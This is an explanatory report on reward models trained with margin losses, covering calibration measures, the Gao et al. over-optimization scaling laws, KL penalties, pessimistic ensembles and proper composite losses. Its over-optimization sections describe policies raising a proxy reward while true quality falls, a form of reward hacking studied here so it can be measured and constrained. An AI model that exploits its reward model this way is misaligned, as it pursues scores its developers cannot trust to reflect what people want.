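# Margin losses, reward model calibration and conservative optimization

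## Reward models, calibration and conservative optimization

A reward model gives a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on preferences, which they collect by having a person or an AI model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training raises the score of the picked response relative to the other. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, usually a chatbot, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call this second model the policy.

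Some developers train a reward model to score the preferred response higher by a set amount, called a margin, rather than just higher. They do this through their choice of training loss, the quantity that training drives down. A margin can help the reward model separate good responses from bad ones, but it may cause problems for conservative optimization. Conservative optimization means improving a policy against a reward model while limiting reliance on scores that may be wrong. The usual methods depend on the size of the score differences as well as on which response scored higher. If a margin inflates the differences, these methods may rely on scores that imply more certainty than the preference data contained.

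### Training on pairs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write Δ for the score gap, the score of one response minus the score of another to the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers the one to the other is then

P = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. A score gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Any function that turns a score gap into a preference probability is called a link.

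Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the field, derives the standard training loss from this formula. For a single pair it is

−log σ(Δ),

where Δ is now the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Equal scores cost 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Training lowers the average of this cost over all the pairs.

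The loss never reaches zero, so if judges always prefer the same response in a pair, training pushes the gap up without limit. Disagreement among judges stops this growth. Suppose 80 out of 100 judges prefer response A to response B. The average loss over the 100 labels is lowest when σ(Δ) is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap Δ of log 4, or about 1.39. A wider gap would reduce the total loss on the 80 labels by less than it would increase the total loss on the other 20. This is why we might be able to interpret σ(Δ) as a probability, although with one label per pair, the model can only estimate such a rate by pooling similar pairs.

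Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, point out that reward training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses, and that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The margin version subtracts an amount m inside the sigmoid:

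−log σ(Δ − m).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as a common extension that ensures a minimum gap between winner and loser. "Ensures" is a little strong, since the loss only penalizes small gaps more heavily. With m = 1, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.31, the same as a gap of 1 under the plain loss. Other losses build in the margin differently. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a report on training open reward models, describes tests of several, including the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which is zero once the gap reaches m.

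A margin can be the same for every pair (fixed) or larger where the preference was stronger (graded). The best-known graded margin comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models. Annotators marked how much better the preferred response was, and in the larger of two variants the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible or unsure preference. The margin raised accuracy on the more clearly separated pairs but also made the scores more extreme. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished after data scaling. As of November 2026, Lambert writes that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice. Lambert also discusses the margin loss in a chapter on regularization, as one of the tools for keeping optimization under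 control, while its critics fear close to the opposite effect.

### What it means for a reward model to be calibrated

Preference calibration means that a reward model's predicted preference probabilities match observed preference rates. When a calibrated model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance of being preferred, judges prefer that response in about 80% of such pairs.

To check this, researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the judges' choices. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs. Each prediction is the probability that the judges prefer the higher-scoring response in a pair, so all the predictions are above 50%.

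| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed preference rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 400 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

A calibrated model would show 60%, 80% and 95% in the fourth column. This one is overconfident, and most so where it is surest.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils such a table down to one number. With n pairs in all and n_b of them in bin b, it is

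ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |observed rate in b − average prediction in b|.

For the table, that is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08, an average error of eight percentage points.

Preference datasets list the winner of every pair, so a researcher who bins pairs by the predicted probability of the listed winner will find an observed win rate of 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this problem by entering each pair twice, once in each direction with opposite labels. If the bins are symmetric around 50%, this gives the same ECE as binning by the predicted probability of the higher-scoring response.

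A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that score steps of reasoning, notes that a predictor which always returns the dataset average has an ECE of zero. The equivalent for preferences is a reward model that gives every response the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if each pair is counted in both orders, but it can't rank responses. The paper also uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), which distinguishes this model from a calibrated one that can rank responses. Lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting 80% for responses that are preferred 80% of the time gives 0.16.

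The reverse failure, accurate ranking with poor calibration, matters more for margins. Doubling every score a reward model gives turns a prediction of 80% into one of 94%, but it leaves the order of every pair unchanged, so accuracy tests cannot detect it. Other neural networks can have the same problem. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration could get worse even while classification errors fell.

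*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gave an early argument for why calibration matters in chatbot training. It plotted the accuracy of a preference model (another name for a reward model) against the score gap and compared the result with the curve for perfect calibration. The fit was good, though slightly worse for a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. If scores are calibrated, the paper argued, a rise in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new policy to the old one. It added that this holds only if the responses resemble those in the training data and the scores stay within the range that the calibration study covered, two conditions that optimization tends to break.

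### Four things called calibration

The word has several meanings in this literature, and they come apart in practice. Preference calibration, as just defined, concerns probabilities for pairs.

People may also call scores calibrated when their spread across responses to the same prompt suits the procedure that will use them. This spread is connected to preference calibration through the link, but a single rescaling can correct the average spread and still leave the gaps far too wide for some prompts and too narrow for others.

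Some reward models give an uncertainty interval for each score, and intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% should contain the true value 90% of the time. In a related test, *RewardUQ* converts the intervals of two scores into a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability, and counts an error whenever a lower bound is above the observed rate or an upper bound is below it. For example, if two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, each ±0.3, the gap is between 0.4 and 1.6, so the preference probability is between 60% and 83%, with a central estimate of 73%. Very wide bounds would always pass this test, so it too needs to be used with another measure.

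The last meaning of calibration applies to the chatbot rather than the reward model. A chatbot is calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure of an answer. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) separates this line of research from work on whether reward models are calibrated. A chatbot could be well calibrated even if the reward model used to train it was not, and vice versa.

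The dispute over margins is mainly about preference calibration, because a margin acts directly on the score gap, which the link function converts into a probability. Thies and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much poor calibration harms the final policy.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can keep raising its score under the model while its true quality falls. The standard measurement of this over-optimization is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

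Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. They compared amounts of optimization using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. It is the average log of the ratio of the new probability to the old, taken over responses from the new policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals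 log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and about 10 for 60,000.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

R = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at d = α/β, so a policy that goes to four times the KL divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, where it held up. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

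Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection error. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for high noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variances, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. True quality would still rise in that case, but more slowly than the proxy score. The decline that Gao and colleagues observe requires noise with a different distribution or another kind of failure, such as a proxy that is wrong specifically on the outputs that optimization favors.

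Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the proxies came out miscalibrated. They corrected this after the experiments by rescaling the proxies' scores to fit softer labels. The correction could not have changed their best-of-N results, because multiplying every score by a positive number changes the margins but leaves the highest score highest. For the same reason, uniformly inflating a calibrated reward model's scores does not change how much plain best-of-N over-optimizes it.

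The safe amount of optimization also depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts the attainable gain at roughly the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The peak gold score grew about that slowly in the experiments, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. More preference data therefore helps but adds little room for optimization, so developers need some other way to constrain the policy.

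### The KL penalty and pessimism

The commonest restraint is a KL penalty. In place of the score alone, training maximizes

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is a reference policy (normally the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning) and β sets the weight of the penalty. This β has nothing to do with the fitted constant in the scaling laws. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. Liu and colleagues explain its purpose: without it, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

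The best policy under this objective has an exact form,

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

for a response y to a prompt x with score r. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β and collecting terms turns it into the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right, plus a quantity that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same.

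The formula shows why the size of a reward gap matters. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy favours the better one by e², or about 7 to 1, at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. For equally likely responses, the odds depend only on Δ/β, so a reward model whose gaps are all twice as wide as they should be has the same effect as a penalty half as strong.

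Even with undistorted scores, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

Pessimism works on the scores themselves. It replaces a score by a lower value when the score is uncertain, most often

lower bound = mean − k × uncertainty,

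with k chosen by the developer. The mean and the uncertainty usually come from an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or their training data. Their average serves as the mean, and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree, as the uncertainty. Suppose one response has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 2.5 and 0.2. Ordinary best-of-N picks the first. With k = 1 the lower bounds are 2.0 and 2.3, and pessimistic best-of-N picks the second. *RewardUQ* lists other uses of the same estimates, such as penalizing uncertain responses during reinforcement learning or filtering them out.

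Pessimism also has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail where one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds, as long as the preference data cover the relevant responses. In practice, pessimism helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the scores are wrong. If all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, their scores will agree and the lower bound will stay close to the mistaken score.

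### Four views of the margin

People can disagree about how margins affect calibration and how much that matters. One view is that a fixed margin makes a reward model overconfident because it widens the gaps between scores more than the preferences justify. Others agree that the scores are distorted but think developers can correct them after training, with a different link function or a rescaling fitted to new preference pairs. Others blame the loss's target rather than margins in general, and expect the model to stay calibrated if the loss aims for a finite gap, a preference probability below 1 or a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. The most sceptical view is that safe optimization depends mostly on other properties of the reward model, such as how well it ranks unfamiliar responses, so fixing its probabilities would do little to prevent over-optimization.

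## The case that a fixed margin makes scores overconfident

The argument that a fixed margin makes a reward model overconfident is mostly arithmetic. The plain loss is lowest when the sigmoid of a pair's score gap equals the share of judges who prefer the first response. A margin moves the optimal gap further from zero, so applying the sigmoid to it gives too high a probability for the response most judges prefer. The size of the error depends on the margin and on how evenly the judges split.

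### The best gap under a margin

Suppose a fraction p of judges prefers response A to response B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. Each judge who prefers A contributes a loss of −log σ(Δ − m). For a judge who prefers B, the gap in favour of the chosen response is −Δ, so the contribution is −log σ(−Δ − m). The average loss is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

The derivative of −log σ(x) is −σ(−x), so the loss is lowest where

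p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ).

The left side is the force with which the labels for A push the gap up, and the right side is the force with which the labels for B push it down. To solve for the gap, write q = p/(1 − p) for the odds of preferring A, and a = e^(−m). The condition then becomes a quadratic equation in e^Δ, and its positive root is

e^Δ = [(q − 1) + √((q − 1)² + 4a²q)] / (2a).

With no margin, a is 1 and the square root simplifies to q + 1, so e^Δ = q and σ(Δ) = p, as with the plain loss. Adding a margin widens the gap for every p above one half.

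The table below shows the probability that the ordinary sigmoid gives for the best gap. The figures were calculated for this report from the formula, not measured on a trained model.

| Judges who prefer A | Prediction, m = 0 | Prediction, m = 1 | Prediction, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| 60% | 60% | 67.5% | 91% |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99.4% |

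When preferences are evenly split, the predicted probability stays at 50% for any margin, because the gradients from the two opposing labels cancel at a score gap of zero. For every other split, the margin moves the prediction further from 50%. On a test set with equal numbers of 60%, 75% and 90% pairs, the ECE would be about 0.08 at m = 1 and 0.21 at m = 3.

A fixed margin makes a modest majority look nearly unanimous because the majority's labels keep pushing hard as the gap widens. For the 60% pair under the plain loss, the majority's push weakens as soon as the gap opens, and the two sides balance at a gap of 0.41. With m = 3, a gap of zero is so far short of the margin that every label pushes at 95% of full strength. The two sides balance only when the majority's push has faded to about two thirds of full strength, at a gap of 2.32.

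The margin distorts the scores unevenly. When the judges are nearly unanimous, it adds almost m to the gap. When they are nearly even, it multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3. Weak preferences therefore look more like strong ones. Without a margin, the gap for a 90% preference is 11 times the gap for a 55% preference, but with m = 3 it is only 3.3 times. The margin does preserve the order, since the best gap still rises with p, and someone who knows m could in principle recover the preference from the gap.

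Judges disagree often enough for a fixed margin to make scores noticeably overconfident. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% between annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. If judges split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would imply a split of 84 to 16. A fixed margin of 1 would raise the probability the reward model gives to the majority's choice from 84% to 92%, and a margin of 3 would raise it to 99%.

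The derivation wrongly treats the gap for each pair as independent of the others. A reward model gives each response one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 69% then prefer A to C. At m = 3, the best gaps for the three pairs taken separately are 2.32, 2.32 and 3.23, but no set of scores can produce these because the first two add up to 4.64. If the three comparisons are equally common, the lowest total loss comes at gaps of 1.81, 1.81 and 3.61. The sigmoid converts these to 86%, 86% and 97%, so the model is still badly overconfident.

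The standard logistic loss, −log σ(Δ), doesn't force this compromise. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that if preferences really follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimizing this loss recovers the true scores up to a constant. Adding a fixed margin to the loss removes this guarantee.

A fixed margin doesn't have this effect with every loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a theoretical paper on preference losses, that it doesn't change which scores minimize the exponential loss, e^(−Δ). Subtracting a margin m from the gap Δ multiplies the whole loss by e^m, and multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. So the overconfidence comes from combining a margin with the logistic loss, which most reward models use.

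### The hinge loss

The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), goes further. Its average over the judges is

p·max(0, m − Δ) + (1 − p)·max(0, m + Δ).

While the gap is between −m and m, increasing it by one unit lowers the loss on labels for A by p and raises the loss on labels for B by 1 − p, so a larger gap lowers the total loss if p is above 50%. Once the gap reaches m, the loss on labels for A is zero, and increasing the gap further only raises the loss on labels for B. The best gap is therefore exactly m for any p between 50% and 100%. At exactly 50%, every gap from −m to m is equally good, and at exactly 100%, every gap of m or more is equally good.

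A pair that splits the judges 51 to 49 thus gets the same gap as one that splits them 99 to 1. With m = 1, the sigmoid turns both gaps into 73%, which is far too confident for the first pair and far too cautious for the second. So "overconfident" is not quite the right word for the hinge loss. The loss keeps only the majority's choice and discards the strength of the preference, which can't be recovered from the gap.

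For some purposes, a model only needs to predict which answer the majority prefers. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a model with the hinge loss to score long answers to questions, many of them from the Stack Exchange forums. For pairs of human answers, they set the margin to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' user vote counts. Pairs with answers from a language model had no votes and got a constant margin by default. They left RLHF outside the paper's scope and tested how well the scores ranked answers, which doesn't depend on whether a score gap of 1 means a majority of 51% or 99%.

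Accuracy tests reveal little about the problem. *Skywork-Reward* compared losses on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The hinge loss averaged 93.3 and the plain Bradley–Terry loss averaged 93.8, a small difference given how differently the two losses treat preference strength. The report didn't measure calibration.

### One label for each pair

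The derivation so far assumes that the training data show the disagreement, with some labels for A and some for B, but many datasets don't. If each pair has one label and no labels conflict, every pair looks unanimous, and a sufficiently flexible model can keep widening the gaps without limit even with no margin. Tang and colleagues write that when a model can separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones, the logistic and hinge losses find a similar dividing line, but the logistic loss keeps increasing the size of the predictions toward infinity. The hinge loss eases this problem because widening a gap beyond m doesn't reduce the loss any further. A squared loss also eases it, by penalizing gaps that are too wide.

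Developers sometimes remove the disagreement on purpose. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually compared each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments into a single label. They discarded 10% of the tasks because the judgments were too far apart, and also left out the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. They filtered the data to avoid training on noise, which is sensible. But a reward model trained on the result is given about 7,000 clear verdicts, and nothing in the loss directly reflects that some of them were close.

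In this setting a margin affects how fast the gap grows. The force on a correctly ordered pair is σ(m − Δ). At a gap of 3, the force is 0.05 without a margin, 0.12 with m = 1 and 0.50 with m = 3, so training with a margin keeps widening a gap that would barely grow under the plain loss. In a simplified case where the gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to this force, it reaches 2.9 after 20 units of time without a margin and 5.7 with m = 3. Over longer runs the difference between the two gaps approaches m, which is also about what the margin adds to the gap for a nearly unanimous pair in the earlier derivation.

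A margin is therefore only part of the cause of overconfidence. A model that trains long enough on labels that don't conflict will become overconfident anyway, and the margin speeds this up. In practice, developers stop training well before the gaps become infinite. Meta trained the reward models in *Llama 2* for a single pass through the data, after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could lead to overfitting. In a single pass, the model can't memorize each pair and has to pool similar pairs, whose labels may well conflict. The formula for disagreeing judges then applies again, at least roughly.

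### Near-identical responses and the argument for a margin

Mohri and Zhong make a related objection that when two responses say nearly the same thing, a large fixed margin "forces the model to hallucinate differences where none exist". Whether this happens depends on the labels. If many judges compare the two responses and split evenly, the best gap is zero at any margin, as the table shows. But if a single judge chooses arbitrarily, the data record a clear win, and the margin adds to the pressure for a wide gap in that arbitrary direction. A fixed margin also exaggerates slight preferences. With m = 3, a 51% preference becomes a prediction of 60%.

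Yet the paper's main thesis is that preference learning needs a margin, and its argument is about ranking. Minimizing ranking errors directly is impractical, so training minimizes a smooth loss in the hope that a low loss implies few errors. Mohri and Zhong prove that a low loss does not guarantee few errors for a broad class of models, which they take to include neural networks.

The proof uses a pair of responses so similar that no model in the class can score them far apart. Say the largest possible gap is 0.01. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, and the best possible model has a loss of 0.688. The first model's loss is almost optimal, but the model fails to rank the pair because the proof counts a tie as a win for the wrong response. To fix this, the paper subtracts a margin inside the loss and derives a bound on ranking error with this change.

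However, the remedy barely helps for the pair in the proof. With m = 3, the tied model has a loss of 3.049 and the best model 3.039, so the gap grows only from 0.005 to about 0.01. The new bound includes an extra term for models that can't reach the margin, and that term is at least 0.997 for this pair. Since a ranking error can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees almost nothing here. The result is more useful where models can reach the margin.

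Mohri and Zhong also prove that the problem disappears on a finite set of pairs whose labels don't conflict, provided the model can rank them all correctly and scale up its scores freely. Their proof lets the gaps grow to infinity. A very low loss then implies a perfect ranking, so someone who only wants the right order has no reason to mind a gap of 20. For calibration, however, the growing gaps are the failure described above. Both sides accept the mathematics, so their disagreement is about what the scores are for.

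Qin and colleagues made an experimental argument for margins. They found that a standard reward model's gaps clustered around zero, and took this to show that the model lacked confidence and could not tell good responses from bad ones. They had GPT-4 grade how much better the preferred response was in each pair, then trained a new model with margins based on those grades. The new model's gaps were more spread out, and its accuracy on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences was 61.7%, up from 60.8%.

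The clustering may have been appropriate, though. If a calibrated model picks the preferred response in 61% of pairs, its average confidence in its picks should be 61%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.44. A model with that accuracy and much wider gaps would be overconfident. The accuracy gain is some evidence that preference strength is useful information for training, but wider gaps alone don't show that the model improved. Qin and colleagues did not check whether the new predictions matched preference rates.

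### The Llama 2 experiment

The best-known experiment on margins in reward models is in the appendix to *Llama 2*. Meta trained three versions of its helpfulness reward model, one with no margin, one with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and one with large margins (the 3, 2, 1 and 0 described earlier). Accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness test set was as follows.

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
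|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The small margins produced most of the gain on the clearest pairs. The large margins did slightly better on those pairs but slightly worse on the near-ties. The averages differ by at most half a point, and Meta gave no error bars for them.

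The margins had a clearer effect on the scores. Meta's plot of test-set scores showed that the margins pushed them toward two clusters, one high and one low, with a sharper split for the large margins. Meta concluded that reward calibration deserved future work because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

A rough check suggests that the large margins would make the model overconfident. The model trained with them agreed with the annotators on 63% of pairs, so its average confidence should also have been 63%. But a score gap of 1, the margin for an only slightly better response, corresponds to 73% confidence, and a gap of 3 corresponds to 95%. The model may have learned gaps narrower than the margins, however, and Meta published neither an ECE nor a comparison of predicted and observed preference rates.

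The experiment is also indirect evidence about fixed margins, because Meta's margins were graded. Near-ties had a margin of zero, so the margin didn't directly widen their score gaps, which a fixed margin would stretch most in proportion to their size. The scores still split into two clusters, which suggests that grading doesn't prevent distortion if the margins are large. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the distortion would have been with a margin of 3 on every pair.

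In the same appendix, Meta also compared the reward models' scores with annotators' ratings of response quality, using a seven-point scale and three reviews per response. Because average scores rose with the ratings, Meta described the models as well calibrated with human preference overall. This is a weaker property than preference calibration, since scores can rise steadily with quality even when the gaps between them are several times too wide. The finding is therefore compatible with the split into clusters.

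Later tests showed little benefit from the margin. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on their own data using Meta's loss, with margins of 1, 2 and 3. Its average on RewardBench was 91.5 with and without the margin. Adding the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6%, but lowered it on reasoning and, from 80.3% to 78.5%, on the benchmark's hard chat questions. When they started instead from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the margin raised the average from 92.7 to 93.0.

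They got better results by multiplying each pair's loss by the preference strength instead of subtracting the strength from the gap, so that strong preferences counted for more in training. This scored 92.7 from the first starting point and 93.7 from the second. If the labels favoring each response in a pair have the same strength, the best gap is the same as under the plain loss. Developers can therefore use preference strength without widening the gaps the way a margin does.

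Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because of diminishing improvements, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and did not cite calibration as a reason. It also continued to filter out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. The removal therefore shows that the margin no longer helped enough to keep in the loss, which a developer could conclude from accuracy alone. It does not show how overconfident the earlier scores were.

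## The case that the distortion can be undone

The ordinary sigmoid turns the score gaps of a reward model trained with a fixed margin into overconfident probabilities. But for each share of judges who prefer one response to another, exactly one gap minimizes the logistic margin loss, and that gap widens as the share rises. A different function could therefore convert the gap into the right probability. On this view, the margin changes the scale of the scores without erasing information.

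### Reading the preference back from the gap

At the best gap, the labels for A and the labels for B push equally hard, so p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ). Solving this for p gives

p = σ(m + Δ) / [σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ)].

For the pair that splits the judges 60 to 40, the best gap with m = 3 is 2.32, which the sigmoid converts to 91%. The new formula uses σ(3 + 2.32) = 0.995 and σ(3 − 2.32) = 0.664, and gives 0.995 / (0.995 + 0.664) = 0.60, which matches the judges' 60% majority.

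This function is a link, like the sigmoid, and "margin link" is a convenient name for it. (Statisticians call it an inverse link, because they use "link" for the function from probability to score.) When m = 0, it reduces to the sigmoid.

| Score gap | Sigmoid | Margin link, m = 1 | Margin link, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 67% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 79% |
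| 5 | 99.3% | 98% | 89% |

The correction also works for finite data. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 pairs, so it gives them all the same score gap, and the labels favor the higher-scored response in 60 of them. If training runs until the loss stops falling, the gap settles at 2.32, which the margin link converts back to 60%.

### Proper composite losses

The theory behind this comes from the study of probability forecasts. A loss, or scoring rule, is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can do no better on average than to report it. The Brier score and the log loss are both proper. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* (Cranko, Williamson and Nock, 2019) traces the idea to statistical work from the 1950s onward. A reward model produces score gaps,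 but a proper loss needs probabilities, so a link is used to convert the gaps into probabilities. A proper loss combined with a link is called a proper composite loss. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is the log loss combined with the sigmoid.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, worked out which link belongs to which loss. If φ(Δ) is the loss on a correctly ordered pair and φ′ is its slope, the loss is proper composite only with the link

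φ′(−Δ) / [φ′(−Δ) + φ′(Δ)].

For the logistic margin loss, φ′(Δ) is −σ(m − Δ), and the formula gives the margin link. They add that any other link will give inconsistent probabilities, unless the loss has flat stretches. So a calibration test that applies the plain sigmoid to a margin-trained model partly measures the tester's choice of link. Thies and colleagues took a similar precaution when they excluded two reward models trained by quantile regression from their tests, because those models' scores don't have the meaning that the Bradley–Terry family requires.

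The exponential loss, which a fixed margin leaves unaffected, has the link σ(2Δ) whatever m is.

The theory doesn't cover the hinge loss. Its slope is −1 below the margin and 0 above it, so the formula returns 50% for every gap between −m and m and 100% for every gap beyond m. The best gap for any majority short of unanimity is exactly m, where the slope is undefined. Squaring the hinge fixes this. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) lists the squared hinge among the proper composite losses, and for max(0, m − Δ)² the link is (m + Δ)/2m. A pair with a 60% majority then gets a gap of 0.2m, and a pair with a 90% majority gets 0.8m.

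When the scores and the loss are both divided by m, the logistic loss with a fixed margin m approaches the hinge loss as m grows. Reid and Williamson study a family of losses that amounts to this rescaled loss, and they use it to explain why the hinge can classify but can't estimate probabilities. On the rescaled axis, the best gaps for a 60% pair and a 90% pair are 0.93 and 1.21 when m = 10, and 0.993 and 1.021 when m = 100. The probabilities can still be recovered from exact gaps at m = 100, but not from a network whose gaps are off by a few percent. This matters little at margins of 1 to 3.

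### One score for each response

The harder problem for the margin link is that the gaps between responses to the same prompt have to add up.

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log-odds of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, and hence 2 for A over C. In shares of judges, that is 73%, 73% and 88%. At m = 3 the best gaps for the three pairs, taken separately, are 3.54, 3.54 and 4.86. But if the first two hold, the gap between A and C must be 7.09. No scores satisfy all three. If the three comparisons are equally common, training ends in a compromise:

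| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Best gap alone | Compromise gap | Sigmoid | Margin link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 3.54 | 3.08 | 96% | 67% |
| B and C | 73% | 3.54 | 3.08 | 96% | 67% |
| A and C | 88% | 4.86 | 6.15 | 99.8% | 96% |

The margin link still cuts the average error from 19 points to 6, but the model is now underconfident about the close pairs and overconfident about the distant one. No single link function can be right for every prompt, because the same gap can correspond to different levels of agreement among judges. For a prompt with only two responses, a gap of 3.08 means that 67% of judges prefer the higher-scoring one, while for this prompt it means 73%.

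The distortion can even reverse the order of two responses. If we add a response D that judges compare only with A, with log-odds of 2.5 in A's favor, and drop the direct comparison of A and C, then every compared pair can have its best gap, and the margin link is exactly right for all of them. C ends up 7.09 below A and D only 5.41 below, so the model ranks D above C, although 62% of judges would prefer C. This happens because the margin loss enlarges each of the two small gaps between A and C by a greater proportion than the one large gap between A and D. The plain loss would have ordered all four responses correctly.

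The plain loss avoids this distortion because its best gap equals the log-odds, which add up along a chain of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Among continuous functions of the log-odds, only proportional ones make the gaps add up in the same way. Menon and Williamson (2016) derive this kind of condition from the theory of proper losses in *Bipartite Ranking*, for the problem of ranking positive items above negative ones. In that problem, the best score for a pair is a difference of two single scores only if the link suits the sigmoid form of the pair probabilities. The logistic and exponential losses meet this condition, but the logistic loss with a fixed margin does not.

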